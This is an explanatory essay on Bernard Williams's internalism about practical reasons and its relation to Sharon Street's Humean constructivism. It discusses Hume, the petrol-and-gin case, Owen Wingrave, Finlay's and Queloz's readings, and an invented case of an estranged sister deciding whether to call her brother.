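# Internal reasons and how far sound deliberation can revise a person's motivations

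## What internal and external reasons are

Philosophers of action disagree about whether a person's reasons for acting depend on what that person already cares about. Bernard Williams (1929–2003), an English moral philosopher, held that they do. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams (1979) argued that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motivations they already have. This view is called internalism about reasons. Externalists reply that some reasons apply to people whatever they care about.

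The reasons a person has then depend largely on what sound thinking includes. If it only corrects factual mistakes, people mostly have the reasons they think they have. If it also includes imagining how things would be, or reconsidering which of one's aims matters more, a person may have many reasons they do not feel at all, and someone else may be able to point them out.

### Reasons that favour and reasons that move

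Philosophers call a consideration that counts in favour of an action a normative reason, and a consideration that in fact moves someone to act a motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. But if the minister is corrupt, she may introduce it because it will help her husband's company, which sells low-sugar drinks. The benefit to the company is then her motivating reason, but it does not justify the tax. One fact can be both kinds of reason, as the reduction in obesity would be for an honest minister who introduced the tax because she cared about obesity.

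Motivating and normative reasons differ most clearly when someone acts on a false belief. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has not, and infidelity could not favour murder anyway, so he had no normative reason to kill her. Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts, and the infidelity Othello believed in was not a fact.

Internalism is the claim that normative reasons depend on motivation, which is more surprising than the same claim about motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's separate entry on the internalism debate, *Reasons for Action* (2008), stresses that internalism concerns normative reasons. From here on, "reason" without an adjective means a normative reason.

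### Hume and the simplest model

The view descends from David Hume's claim that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will", which he set out to prove in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He divided reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration, as in arithmetic, traces relations between ideas. A merchant uses it to add up his accounts, but only because he has debts to pay and goods to buy. The other kind discovers causes and effects, but learning that one thing causes another does not move a person who is indifferent to both. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it. Hume therefore called reason the "slave of the passions", using "passions" to cover both desires and emotions.

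Hume's second argument is that a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent the world, any more than thirst does, so it cannot be false or contradict reason. He allowed that people may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he thought, the fault lies in the judgment and not in the passion. He might long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but the longing stops once someone convinces him that he is mistaken. Where there is no mistake, reason gives no grounds for criticizing the passion. Hume even held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. The passage therefore allows factual correction, which means replacing a person's false beliefs and supplying missing ones while leaving their aims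 as they are, but no other criticism of what people want.

Hume thought some desires are so calm that we know them more by their effects than by any sensation, and that we easily mistake them for reason. Kindness to children is one of his examples. So a follower of Hume can accept that someone wants a thing without feeling much about it.

All of this concerns what moves us. To get a theory of normative reasons, we need a further claim. The simplest is that a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would serve one of their desires. For example, if Ronnie wants to dance and there will be dancing at the party, then Ronnie has a reason to go. Williams called this the "sub-Humean model" because he thought Hume's own views were more complicated, and scholars still dispute whether Hume held any theory of this sort. Williams started from this model and tried to repair it.

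### Gin, petrol and the motivational set

The first correction concerns false belief. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic, and he believes the bottle in front of him contains gin when it actually contains petrol. Does he have a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it?

Williams thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol, and natural to say that he only thinks he has one. But he also saw that if the man drinks it, his desire and belief explain his action just as they would if the belief were true. Williams still denied that the man had a reason, because internal reasons would then only explain behaviour and would have no bearing on whether the person was thinking well. He amended the model so that a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong in thinking that the action would serve it. The petrol drinker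 has no reason on either description of his desire. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, he wants it only because he falsely believes it is gin. If he wants gin, his desire involves no mistake, but this drink will not satisfy it.

Williams's example goes a small but important step beyond Hume's fruit. Hume described how the longing stops once someone exposes the error. Williams was describing the man before anyone has corrected him, when he still wants to drink what is in the bottle but has no reason to.

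A person may also have a reason without knowing it, because they lack a fact that would, given what they care about, dispose them to act. Williams limited this roughly to facts that bear fairly closely and immediately on what the person is doing. Otherwise, he thought, we should say only that they *would* have a reason if they knew. Anomaly (2008), in *Internal Reasons and the Ought-Implies-Can Principle*, shows why such a limit is needed. If every fact counted, however inaccessible, then Hippocrates had a reason to prescribe penicillin to plague victims in 430 BCE, because of what certain Greek forest fungi could do. Anomaly finds that absurd, and it is hard not to agree.

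The second repair concerns the word "desire", which is too narrow. Williams called everything that can move a person their "subjective motivational set", or S. It contains ordinary desires, but also loyalties, projects, dispositions of evaluation (such as a tendency to admire courage) and patterns of emotional reaction. None of these has to be selfish, and people do not have to think about their own motivational set when they deliberate. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, gives the example of someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration. Such a person thinks about human beings and what they deserve, and would be missing the point if they consulted their own motivations first. Queloz compares the motivational set to the eyes, which make sight possible but do not appear in the field of view.

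Williams thought that a person could need something, have no false beliefs about it, deliberate well, and still have no interest in getting it. Such a person has no internal reason to pursue what they need. He added that these are strong assumptions and that we can seldom know they hold. When a man denies caring about his health and we still insist that he has reason to take his medicine, we probably suspect that at some level he wants to be well. Our claim is then still about his motivations, though it is an optimistic one. It is less clear what we would mean if we gave up that suspicion and still insisted.

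### Owen Wingrave

Williams took a case of that kind from Henry James's story "Owen Wingrave", which Benjamin Britten made into an opera. Owen is a gifted young man studying for entry to the army, his family's profession for three hundred years. His reading about the great commanders persuades him that war is barbarous, and he announces that he will not become a soldier. His aunt and his grandfather, an old soldier, are appalled. They tell him that he is disgracing the family name and cut him out of their wills, but he does not give way.

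Williams imagined Owen Wingrave's family saying that there is a reason for Owen to join the army. The sentence has two readings. On the internal reading, it implies that Owen has some motive that joining would serve, and it is false if he has no such motive. On the external reading, nothing about Owen's motivations could show it to be false. A speaker who intends the internal reading would withdraw the sentence on learning that no amount of sound deliberation from Owen's motivational set would lead him to join. The Wingraves would not withdraw it, so they intend the external reading.

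If Owen had cared about his inheritance, the threat to it would have given him an internal reason to enlist, though not the one his family wanted him to have, since they wanted him to enlist for the honour of the Wingraves. In James's story, he says he does not care about the loss, but he does mind disappointing his tutor, and the family portraits unnerve him. Williams describes a simpler Owen, who hates everything about military life and whose desires *all* lead away from it. Williams's argument needs someone whose motivations provide no route to the action, and such people may be rare in real life.

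Williams began with two readings of a sentence and left open whether they correspond to two kinds of reason. He concluded that the only true claims about reasons are internal ones. Harrison and Craig (1998) write in *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* that, on this view, the requirements of justice give me a reason to act only if I want to be just. Many philosophers have understandably resisted this view. Harrison and Craig also warn that the labels can mislead. Williams uses "internal" to mean internal to the person, whereas many other writers use it to mean internal to morality, which nearly reverses the terms.

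### The formula

By the time of *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (1995), Williams had moved from describing reasons in terms of serving desires to describing them in terms of deliberation. *Practical reason* (2006), a book chapter on his account, quotes his preferred version, which dates from 2001: a person A has a reason to φ (where φ stands for any action) "only if there is a sound deliberative route" from A's motivational set to A's φ-ing. A sound deliberative route is a course of thinking, free of factual and logical error, that leads from the motivational set to the action. An internal reason is one that a person has only because there is such a route. External reasons, if there are any, would hold for a person even without one.

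The words "only if" make a route necessary for having a reason, but they do not make it sufficient. Williams also believed it was sufficient, though as Anomaly points out, he declined to argue for this. The omission matters little to someone who wants to deny that Owen has a reason to enlist, but it matters more to anyone who hopes to use the view to tell people about reasons they do have.

A person can also have a reason to do something without having most reason to do it. If a joke is funny, you have a reason to tell it, but if it will embarrass someone in the room, you also have a reason, very likely a better one, to keep quiet. Williams was explicit that a person can have reason to do many things that they have stronger reason not to do. So "you have a reason to call him" is a weaker claim than "you should call him", although in conversation the first can easily sound like the second.

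### Mara's case

Suppose Mara and her brother have not spoken for years. She sincerely tells an assistant that she has no wish to contact him, and the assistant considers replying that she has a reason to call him. Mara says and feels the same things in all four versions below, but they differ in what would happen if she thought further.

- **Version A.** Mara believes that her brother chose to miss their mother's funeral. In fact he was in hospital. If she knew that, she would want to call him. What she lacks is a factual correction.
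- **Version B.** Mara knows about the hospital and has every other fact that bears on the matter. She has never pictured a meeting in any detail, though, and if she did, she would want one. The difference is one of vividness: how concretely and forcefully she pictures something, as distinct from whether she believes it.
- **Version C.** Mara has the facts, and nothing new comes to her imagination. She cares about family loyalty and she cares about peace and quiet, and up to now peace and quiet has won. On reflection she would put loyalty first. This is a reordering, a change in which of her existing aims takes precedence when they conflict.
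- **Version D.** Mara has the facts, has pictured the meeting and has thought hard about her priorities. Nothing she cares about leads to the call.

In which of these versions is it true to tell Mara, "you have a reason to call him"?

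## Williams's view: deliberation includes imagination and has no fixed limit

Whether Mara has a reason to call her brother depends on what counts as deliberating, which Williams never defined. In *Internal and external reasons*, he put forward four propositions about internal reason statements, gave examples of what people do when they deliberate, and then argued that all reasons are internal. Near the end, he admitted that there is no sharp line between deliberation and other ways of coming to want something.

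### Four propositions

In plain words, the propositions are:

1. A statement that someone has an internal reason is false if their motivational set contains nothing suitable to support it.
2. A false belief can stop a desire from giving someone a reason to act, as in the case of the gin and petrol.
3. People can be wrong about their own internal reasons. They may think they have one when they do not, and they may have one without knowing it.
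4. People can discover their internal reasons by deliberating.

The claim about missing motivations is true by definition, since it is what Williams meant by calling a reason statement internal.

People can be wrong about their own reasons because they lack a fact or because they don't know what they care about. Williams allowed that an unrecognised desire can give someone a reason, but only if the action is rationally related to it. Roughly, he meant that doing the thing could be the answer to a question that arises partly from the desire. Unconscious desires often fail this test. They may explain what a person does, but the connection may be only symbolic. To take an example Williams didn't use, Lady Macbeth's guilt explains why she keeps rubbing her hands, but rubbing them is no answer to the question of what to do about a murder. Similarly, a buried wish to see her brother would give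 Mara a reason to call him. But if she is really grieving for her mother, and her brother has merely come to stand for her mother, the grief might explain a call without giving her a reason to make one.

The last proposition implies that if other people are right that Mara has an internal reason to call, she could reach that conclusion herself by deliberating.

### What people do when they deliberate

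Williams started from a simple model in which the only kind of practical thinking is finding the means to an end. He thought that discovering a means was not itself practical reasoning. Someone who learns that the 9.40 train goes to Leeds has learned a fact about trains. Practical reasoning begins when someone who wants to go to Leeds concludes that the train is the most convenient, cheapest or most pleasant way to get there. Her other concerns, such as a dislike of motorways, will influence that conclusion.

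People also deliberate about how to fit their aims together. A man who wants a long lunch and a swim can have both if he swims first. Sometimes no arrangement will work. If a woman wants to take a job in Canada and also to live near her elderly father, she has to consider which she gives more weight. Williams added that she need not be comparing how much of some single thing, such as happiness, each option supplies.

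Some ends are too vague to pursue until we decide what would count as achieving them. Williams's example is an entertaining evening. If someone settles on playing cards with friends, the card game would *be* the entertaining evening, not a cause of it.

Williams also counted imagination as part of deliberation. Suppose a couple plan to retire to a remote island. They know that the ferry runs twice a week, that the dentist is on the mainland and that it gets dark at half past three in December. The husband then pictures a December Tuesday there, with a sore tooth and nothing to do, and he no longer wants to go, although he has learned no new facts. Williams would say that the husband had only *thought* he had a reason to move, because he had not imagined concretely enough what it would be like. Imagination can also create new desires. Other people may help with either kind of change, and Williams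 explicitly mentioned "the persuasions of others". He thought these possibilities mattered in politics too. A voter might stop supporting a war after hearing a survivor describe one bombed street.

Deliberation can therefore give people a reason to do something they had not considered, or another reason to do what they already had reason to do. It can also remove a desire. Williams concluded that we should not think of the motivational set as "statically given".

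Williams describes gaining and losing a desire somewhat differently, though. When imagination removes a desire, he describes the person as having been wrong about their reasons, but when it adds one, he says that imagination *creates* the desire, which sounds less like discovering a reason that was already there. His later formula treats the two cases alike. If a sound deliberative route is enough for having a reason, then a person who would gain the desire by imagining already has the reason before they imagine anything.

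On that account, Mara has a reason to call her brother in version A, where she lacks a fact, in version B, where she has never pictured the meeting, and in version C, where she would put loyalty first on reflection. She lacks a reason only in version D. The verdicts on B and C rest on the assumption that picturing and weighing can reveal reasons as well as produce new wishes. Williams relied on this assumption in 1979 but did not argue for it.

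### The man who does not want his medicine

Because people can deliberate in so many ways, it is hard to show that someone has *no* reason to do something. The man who needs medicine, for example, says that he has no interest in his health. But he may want to finish building a boat, and need the medicine to do it. He may falsely believe that his illness will be painless. Or he may know that it will be painful but never have pictured what the last months would be like. In any of these cases he could have an internal reason to take the medicine.

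The man lacks an internal reason to take the medicine only if there is no route of any of these kinds. Williams wrote that in that case we "do have to say" he has no such reason, which suggests some reluctance. He could have avoided this conclusion by including needs in the motivational set whether or not they move anyone, but the set contains only things that can move a person, so a need that could never move the man would not belong in it.

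The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because the medicine would still do the man good and his family may have excellent reasons to want him to take it. Williams thought it could be sensible to call someone imprudent, selfish or cruel even if they had no internal reason to behave differently. But he denied that restating such a criticism as a claim about the person's reasons adds anything to it.

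### The argument from explanation

Williams denies that the man has an external reason to take his medicine. His argument starts from the fact that people sometimes act for reasons. If something is a reason for acting, somebody could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what they did. Suppose Owen Wingrave has an external reason to join the army. This could not by itself explain his joining, because it was already true when he had no motivation to join, and only something that motivates people can explain what they do intentionally.

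Williams suggested that the missing link would have to be a belief. Owen might come to believe that his family's tradition of military honour is a reason for him to enlist, and enlist because of that belief. Williams granted that such a belief would motivate him, allowing for weakness of will. But someone who believes this already has a disposition to act on it, along with the feelings and habits of approval that go with the belief. So once Owen believes it, he has an internal reason. We cannot learn from his state of mind at that point what his family were claiming earlier, when he did not believe it.

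We therefore have to ask how Owen could *come* to believe it, and so acquire a motivation he lacked. A defender of external reasons wants Owen to be motivated because he has come to believe the claim, and to have come to believe it by thinking about the matter correctly, so it isn't enough for his family to win him over with a moving speech. The external claim must then imply something like the claim that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would come to be motivated to enlist, whatever motivations he began with.

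Williams thought that all such claims were very probably false. By hypothesis, Owen has no motivation from which he could deliberate his way to wanting to enlist. If he had one, he would already have an internal reason to enlist. The defender of external reasons needs Owen to be able to reach a new motivation rationally from his old ones, but not by any of the kinds of deliberation that would give him an internal reason. Williams saw no reason to think this was possible.

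Williams considered the reply that every rational person may have a general disposition to do whatever they believe they have reason to do. The belief would then be enough to move Owen, even though nothing else in him favours the army. Williams answered that this only postpones the problem, because the disposition explains what would happen once Owen had the belief, but not what he would be believing or how it could be true.

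### Finlay's reading

Many philosophers have found this argument surprisingly weak. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, argued that they have misunderstood it.

On the standard reading, a consideration can be a reason for someone, say Owen, only if it can motivate him, which requires something in his motivational set that makes this possible. An external reason is one for which the set contains no such element. The difficulty is in saying what "can" means and what the set contains. If "can motivate Owen" means "would motivate him if he were ideally rational", an opponent can reply that an ideally rational Owen would care about things the actual Owen does not. If it means "would motivate him if he deliberated soundly", an opponent may ask why reasons should have to pass this test.

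The motivational set causes similar difficulties. If it contains only desires and states like them, Williams needed the disputed theory that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. He also overlooked the possibility that deliberation might produce a new desire. If the set includes every disposition to be moved, everybody agrees that action depends on it, but the argument assumes without argument that reasons depend on it too.

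Finlay thinks that Williams was making a claim about meaning. To call a fact a reason for someone to act is to say that it explains why they would be motivated to act if they deliberated soundly. For example, the fact that a glass contains gin is a reason for a man to drink from it if it explains why he would want to drink from it once he was free of error. The idea goes back to a 1963 article by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, which treated the reasons that justify an action as a kind of explanation of it. According to Finlay, Williams kept this connection and added the condition of sound deliberation, so that a man who mistakes petrol for gin does not thereby have a reason to drink it. An external reason for Owen to enlist would then have to explain why he would be motivated to enlist without depending on anything in his psychology, and nothing could do that.

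This also makes better sense of Williams's answer about the general disposition to act on reasons. Finlay compares the reply Williams rejected to Baron Munchausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Owen would be moved if he concluded that family honour was a reason, but he would be moved just as well if he concluded that anything else was. So the fact that the conclusion would move him gives him no grounds for drawing it.

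The text supports Finlay here, since a philosopher who thought that all motivation comes from existing desires could hardly have written that imagination creates new ones. But Finlay does not claim that the argument succeeds, and he considers the premise about meaning its weakest point. Even if a reason is a kind of explanation, it might explain why *to* act, or why acting would be good in some respect, without explaining why the person would act. An externalist can therefore still avoid the argument's conclusion by rejecting Williams's account of what a reason is.

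If Finlay is right, Williams's target was the view that people can recognise a reason as theirs without knowing anything about their own psychology. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel was the best-known defender of that view at the time, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* likewise presents the 1979 paper as a response to Nagel, who had argued that anyone capable of practical reasoning is already committed to taking other people's interests into account. Williams held that the reasons people can reach by sound deliberation depend on the motivations they start with, so deliberation need not lead everyone to moral reasons.

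### Reasoning, inspiration and conversion

All this assumes that Owen has no motivation from which he could deliberate his way to joining the army. But Williams described deliberation vaguely and allowed imagination to add to what a person wants, so it is unclear how we could tell where deliberation from a given starting point will end.

Williams raised this objection himself and agreed that we cannot always tell whether deliberation produced a change in someone's motivations. He thought practical reasoning was a kind of search that uses imagination, and he placed it on a continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion, with "no fixed boundaries" in between. A banker who reads the Gospels and gives away his money may have worked out what his long-standing concern for the poor required of him, or he may have acquired a quite new concern. There may be no definite answer about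 which happened.

Williams counted it as a merit of his theory that it preserves and explains this unclarity. We are often unsure whether someone has a reason, and on his view we should be, because we are often unsure what they could reach by deliberating. He thought the vagueness was a problem only for his opponents. Someone who insists that Owen has a reason to enlist, whatever Owen cares about, seems to be accusing him of irrationality, and that accusation needs a precise standard that binds every rational person. An internal claim involves no such accusation. Finlay adds that the internalist can leave the standard open, because explaining someone's action only requires appealing to that person's psychology.

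Finlay also reports an objection by Rachel Cohon that is harder to dismiss. Williams claimed that what people can reach by deliberating depends on what already motivates them, but we cannot assess this claim without some idea of what deliberating is. His remarks about persuasion show the difficulty. He allowed that other people's persuasion may help someone deliberate, but said that a defender of external reasons could not rely on the Wingraves' moving rhetoric. Both kinds of talk leave the listener with a new desire, so the most natural way to distinguish them is by how they produce it. An old soldier who describes life in a regiment and gives Owen a more concrete sense of what joining would involve seems to be helping him deliberate, while a grandfather who carries him away with the splendour of his voice does not. But good persuaders usually inform and stir their listeners at the same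 time, and Williams gave no rule for such cases.

### Guiding deliberation or explaining reasons

Williams's thesis might be a test that Mara should apply when she decides whether to call, by looking for some motivation of her own before accepting that she has a reason. Or it might only explain what makes it true that people have reasons, in which case she need not think about it. Queloz argues for the explanatory reading, because the thesis would otherwise conflict with Williams's later work.

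A rule that told people to inspect their motivations before accepting a reason would conflict most clearly with Williams's criticism of what he called moral self-indulgence. A generous woman who sees that her friend needs money gives him some, and her attention is on the friend. A self-indulgent giver thinks about his own generosity and enjoys seeing it in action. Williams thought this was an ethical fault as well as an odd way to think, because the self-indulgent giver cares about the wrong thing. Because the rule would encourage that fault, Queloz holds that people's motivations show in what they notice and what carries weight with them, but are not what they think about.

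Finlay believes that in at least some deliberation people use their own motivations as evidence about what they would do if they deliberated soundly. He cites Williams's doubts about unconscious desires, which make sense if people have to be aware of a motivation to reason from it. But Queloz quotes a passage from Williams's last book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), which says that a person's conviction about what it makes sense to do *expresses* their motivation, and denies that the motivation serves mainly as evidence for what it makes sense to do. Finlay's model is hard to reconcile with that passage as an account of how people ordinarily make up their minds.

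It is a better account of giving advice. Mara may find herself thinking that her brother must be lonely, and she does not need to know which of her loyalties makes this matter to her. Her adviser does need to know, because the adviser has different loyalties. Williams compared the internalist to "an imaginative and informed advisor" who takes "If I were you" seriously. As Queloz explains, such an adviser needs a much more explicit picture of what someone cares about than that person needs for their own decisions, and can get it only by learning a good deal about them.

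The explanatory reading has a drawback. The philosopher Brad Hooker worried that internalism would become "impotent" if people could deliberate from objective values without mentioning their own motivations. Queloz partly agrees. Someone can properly give to famine relief just because the famine is severe, and internalism does not require them to stop. He thinks it can still influence deliberation indirectly, by making people more or less confident in a whole class of reasons. Williams tried to do this for truthfulness by arguing that treating truth as valuable in itself serves other needs people already have. Anyone who accepts this argument may feel more confident in being moved by considerations of truthfulness. Other practices might look worse once we understood which motivations they served.

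### What the view still excludes

Williams's account of deliberation is so loose that his theory may seem to exclude nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some forms of internalism are trivially true, such as the claim that people who have a reason to do something would be motivated to do it if they were motivated to do everything they have reason to do. Williams's thesis would be almost as empty if every change in motivation counted as sound deliberation. Owen would then have a reason to join the army if a blow to the head could make him want to.

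The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* tests the thesis on a bank robber who says that not robbing banks would achieve nothing he cares about. This is unlikely to be true, because he probably wants to belong to society or to have other people's love and admiration, and there is very probably a sound route from either motive to not robbing banks. Since nearly everyone has some such motive, nearly everyone has an internal reason to do what a sensible morality asks. But a robber with no such motives would have no reason to stop, and many moral philosophers have thought that nobody could be exempt in this way, even in principle.

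The entry also denies that brainwashing, or any other violence to a person's ability to deliberate, can show that they have a reason. Williams needs only a clear end to his continuum, and this provides one. Some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't, even though no exact number of hairs separates them. Similarly, correcting Owen's false beliefs about army life is clearly part of deliberation, while drugging him until he feels warlike clearly isn't, and religious conversion is somewhere in between.

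Williams ended *Internal and external reasons* with questions and short answers that show what he thought he had ruled out. He held that we can define kinds of rationality that are not purely egoistic, or that involve more than choosing means to ends. He denied that we can define one on which the rational action for a person is in no way relative to their existing motivations. He also said that we cannot necessarily show that a complete egoist is irrational not to pursue unselfish ends, and that irrationality is not usually what is wrong with egoists.

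Immanuel Kant thought that anyone who deliberated correctly would recognise the demands of morality, whatever they cared about to begin with. Williams later described this view as a limiting case of internalism. He disagreed with Kant, but he needed further arguments to show that Kant was wrong.

So the thesis mainly rules out defending a claim about someone's reasons without appealing to facts about that person. The Wingraves cannot insist that Owen has a reason to enlist while treating every fact about him as irrelevant. Nor can Mara's adviser say that she has a reason to call simply because it is bad for brothers and sisters to be estranged. The adviser has to believe that something in Mara's motivations would lead her to call.

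That belief is much easier to support than to refute. One sound route is enough to show that Mara has a reason, but to show that she has none, we would have to rule out every route, and nobody can list them all. We can stipulate that there is no route in Version D because it is an invented case, but we could never be so sure about a real person. Williams's later wording makes refutation harder still, since it requires only that someone *could* reach the conclusion by a sound route, not that they would. An adviser with a little imagination can nearly always think of a route that might lead Mara to the telephone, and may then tell her that she has a reason without knowing whether that route is open to her.

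## How Humean constructivism developed Williams's idea

The American philosopher Sharon Street later gave a more definite account than Williams of how reasons arise from what a person already cares about, first in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008) and then in papers of 2010 and 2012. Her view, Humean constructivism, holds that a person's reasons are whatever follows from their own evaluative standpoint, meaning everything they value or take to be a reason. On this view, nothing guarantees that everyone will share any particular aim.

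### Withstanding scrutiny

Street thinks that things are valuable because we value them, but also that people often get their own reasons wrong. These views seem to conflict, because if valuing something makes it valuable, there seems to be nothing to be mistaken about. Her solution is that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if the judgment that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" that person's other judgments about reasons. She means this as an account of what having a reason consists in, so if the judgment fails this scrutiny, the person has no such reason.

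In *Aligning with the Good*, Mitchell-Yellin (2015) gives the example of a man who thinks his desire to dance is a reason to go to a party, but also thinks dancing is worthless. His low opinion of dancing undermines his judgment about the party. But he can question that opinion too, and if he gives it up, his desire may be a reason to go after all. Mitchell-Yellin compares this to Neurath's boat, which sailors must repair at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others.

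The test also takes account of non-normative facts, which do not concern what anyone should do, such as the fact that a plant is poisonous. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, finds two rules for combining these facts with a person's judgments. The first is that if people judge that they have conclusive reason to pursue an end, they have a reason to take the necessary means to it. The second is that nobody can judge both that they have a reason to do something and that they have no reason to do it.

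Street holds that these rules describe what judging is. If they were instructions that everyone ought to follow, there would be reasons that came from nobody's standpoint, and the theory would contradict itself. Someone without children does not count as a parent, and in a similar way someone can fail to count as making a judgment. If a man says that he absolutely must be home by midnight and knows that only the last train will get him there, but insists that he has no reason whatever to catch it, Street would say that he has not really judged that he must be home.

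Street does not restrict which values a person may start with or which reasons may result. Greif compares this with John Rawls's example of a series of fair bets. Any final distribution of the money is fair, because the only standard of fairness that applies to it is whether the betting was fair.

The thesis *Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Reason* describes this procedure as the reasoning of real people, unlike versions of constructivism based on what a flawless reasoner would conclude. Street does start from people's actual judgments. But Greif holds that people have the reasons that follow from their standpoint whether or not they ever work them out, and this fits Street's examples better. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) also rejected the common description of constructivism as a view about procedures and proposed defining it by the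 practical standpoint instead.

### A poisonous plant and a trip to Rome

Street imagines two simple organisms, each with a single conscious value: one values its own survival and the other its own death. Neither is making a mistake, because neither has a second value to test the first against, and no outside standard applies to them. Each then finds a plant without knowing that it is poisonous. The organism that values survival has a reason not to eat the plant, even if it thinks the plant is food, while the organism that values death has a reason to eat it. If the plant were nutritious, their reasons would be reversed.

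So an organism with only one value can still be wrong about its reasons, because the value sets the standard and the facts about the plant determine what meets it. Like the man who mistook petrol for gin, the organism needs only a factual correction.

Street's human example is a woman who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately but does not know that flying is the only way to do so. If she did know, and still said with full awareness that she had no reason at all to get on a plane, Street would deny that she had really judged that she must get to Rome. Making that judgment involves taking herself to have a reason to do what getting there requires.

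Street then extends this to the woman who does not know about the trains. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* quotes Street's argument that when you judge that you have reason to pursue an end, you also judge that you have reason to take the means, "whatever those may be". The traveller has implicitly judged that she has a reason to fly, although she would deny it if asked. In Street's phrase, she has this reason "by her own lights", so a travel agent who tells her to fly is not imposing a new aim on her.

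### Caligula

The organism that values death is not mistaken to value it, and Street accepts the same conclusion about people. The usual example, from the American philosopher Allan Gibbard, is an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. He has all the facts, and nothing else he values counts against torture, so on Street's view he has most reason to torture people. The historical Caligula is a poor example, since he presumably valued his life and his own guards murdered him.

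Kantian constructivists also derive a person's reasons from that person's standpoint, but they hold that some moral judgments follow from every possible standpoint. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity. If she is right, there could be no coherent Caligula. Street denies that valuing by itself commits anyone to morality. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes a 2010 passage in which she says that similarities in human beings' reasons rest on "contingent similarities in people's evaluative starting points and circumstances". On her view, most of us have reasons to be kind because human beings are broadly alike.

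Caligula's victims still have every reason to stop him, because their reasons come from their own standpoints, not his. But it would be false to tell him that he has a reason to stop. Williams's view has the same consequence for a bank robber with no motive to stop.

According to Guardo, Street later allowed one exception, arguing that everyone has conclusive reason to accept constructivism itself, whatever their standpoint. Guardo thinks this conflicts with Street's view that reasons for belief also depend on a person's standpoint, because on that view someone with odd enough standards of evidence would have no such reason.

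### In what sense Williams came first

Williams's 1979 paper predates the use of "constructivism" in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) traces the word's entry into moral theory to Rawls's 1980 lectures, and Rawls used it for an interpretation of Kant. Calling Williams a Humean constructivist would therefore be applying a later label to his work.

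Guardo calls Williams a constructivist, naming him alongside Street and citing Williams's 1979 paper, but Mitchell-Yellin remarks that philosophers do not usually consider Williams's view constructivist. According to Berker (2013), in *Applications in Metaethics*, Street treats Williams as a leading example of an antirealist, by which she means someone who thinks that no reasons hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. This category is wider than constructivism, since a person can be an antirealist in this sense without being a constructivist.

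Street takes from Williams the idea that the truth of claims about someone's reasons depends on that person's point of view. Greif connects this with Williams's model of the adviser who says "If I were you". So for Street, as for Williams, the Wingraves cannot establish that Owen has a reason to enlist by appealing to their own values, though Owen may be wrong about what follows from his.

Williams can fairly be called a forerunner of Humean constructivism, because he tied reasons to the individual's starting point and denied that everyone must reach the same conclusions. But calling him a Humean constructivist without qualification is misleading, because he and Street differ on what that starting point consists of and what follows from it.

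### Where the two views differ

Williams's formula gives only a necessary condition for having a reason. Street defines what it is to have a reason, so meeting her definition is both necessary and sufficient. An adviser who knows Mara's values and the relevant facts could use Street's definition to show that Mara has a reason to call her brother, but could use Williams's condition to show at most that she lacks one. Street's account is also broader, covering reasons for belief as well as action.

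Another difference is that Williams started from a person's whole motivational set, including habits of feeling, while Street's definition mentions only judgments about reasons. Suppose Mara softens whenever she hears her brother's name, but considers this a weakness and not a reason for anything. Her softening belongs to her motivational set, so for Williams sound deliberation might begin there. On a strict reading of Street, it does not count as a starting point, because Mara does not take it to favour any action.

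A less strict reading is possible. Berker points out that when Street argues against realism, she speaks of "evaluative attitudes", which include desires and unreflective tendencies to experience something as counting in favour of an action. She also equates valuing something with judging that one has reason to promote it. If Mara cannot help seeing her brother's loneliness as calling for a response, perhaps she values his company after all, despite what she says about weakness.

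The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that judgments alone cannot make up a person's standpoint. A father's love for his children gives him reasons to get up early and play with them, but he does not think strangers are mistaken if they fail to love his children as he does. His love therefore seems to be a commitment of his own and not a judgment about what is valuable. Mitchell-Yellin replies that judging something valuable differs from valuing it. He thinks a life of meditation on a mountaintop is worthwhile, but he has no inclination to live it and is not sad to miss it. Following Samuel Scheffler, he says that people who value a thing also respond to it emotionally, think those responses appropriate, and have certain motivations. Mitchell-Yellin proposes that a person's standpoint consists only of judgments that come with such a commitment.

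This makes the standpoint more realistic but also brings Street's view closer to Williams's. According to Mitchell-Yellin, Michael Ridge has argued that Street's view amounts to something like Williams's anyway. A standpoint that includes loves and emotional habits begins to resemble the motivational set, while one that excludes them omits much of what people live for.

Williams and Street differ most on what can follow from a person's starting point. Williams left deliberation open-ended and counted imagination as part of it. In her 2008 paper, Street wrote about what judging itself commits a person to. By 2012, Greif notes, she held that reasons follow from a standpoint "as a logical or instrumental matter". Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, argues that Street still needs a semantic theory, but Street's account is plainly tighter than Williams's.

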